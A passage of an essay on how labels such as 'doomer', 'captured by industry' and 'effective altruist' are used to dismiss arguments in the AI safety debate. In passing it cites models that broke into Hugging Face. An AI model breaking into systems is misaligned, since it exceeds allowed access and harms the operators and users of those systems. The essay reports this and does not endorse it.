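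The figure also needs careful reading, because someone can think the risk of extinction is moderate and still worry more about next month's rent. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, had found that people rank extinction lowest among their worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships.

The label may have a greater effect on people in the industry. The journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become an insult for pessimists who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. She thinks it discourages impressionable young people from working on safety, and says it has been "extremely effective" in Washington. She thinks technical safety research has suffered less, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. Sun talks to many researchers, but these are one person's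 impressions, mostly about what young people choose to work on.

There is little direct evidence that fear of the label silences employees. Coxon said that senior people express fears privately that they soften in the press. They may dread being called doomers, but they might equally be thinking of the share price or their colleagues' feelings. Companies do have a reason to discourage such talk. Before its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). An employee who reads that warning and owns shares may hesitate before posting. An anonymous survey asking staff what had stopped them from speaking would provide better evidence.

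If the label does keep people quiet, it probably silences mainly employees who aren't effective altruists, whose warnings would be the strongest evidence. Suppose 100 employees have a serious worry, and 20 of them are committed effective altruists. The label deters only two of those 20, because they are used to the insult, but it deters 60 of the other 80, who don't want people to think they have joined a cult. The public then hears from 18 effective altruists and 20 others. The movement's share of the warners has risen from 20% to 47%, which makes the label look more accurate.

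### "Captured by industry"

People worried about AI also label sceptics, by saying they work for the industry. Sacks is an obvious target. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI and crypto investments who has steered Trump's policy to the industry's benefit. That is a serious complaint about a man who advises a president, even if all his advice is good, because the public is entitled to advice from people who don't profit from it. The complaint becomes a substitute for an answer when someone uses it to dismiss what he says about China.

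Journalists can do the same. Sun says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. They learned to ask this after cryptocurrency companies promised to change the world and mostly didn't. The question is a sensible first one, but an editor who stopped there would have missed the models that broke into Hugging Face. Sun asks people in companies, universities, both political parties and independent institutes, and takes a claim more seriously when they agree.

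Critics who think the industry is too powerful also use the label "effective altruist". When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 told readers not to glorify the company, citing its alignment with effective altruists, whom it introduced with Timnit Gebru's phrase "a dangerous cult". Hegseth had used the same association to condemn the refusal. Anthropic's ties to effective altruists may help readers decide whether to admire the company, but not whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance.

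In medicine, the same habit can lead parents to ask who paid for vaccine trials without examining the trials themselves. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites include the claim that conflicts of interest are widespread in biomedicine. Vaccines prevent measles even though such conflicts exist and drug companies have hidden bad results. In the AI debate, someone who thinks Sacks is wrong about China can leave his investments aside and explain how inspectors would catch a country that cheated on a slowdown.
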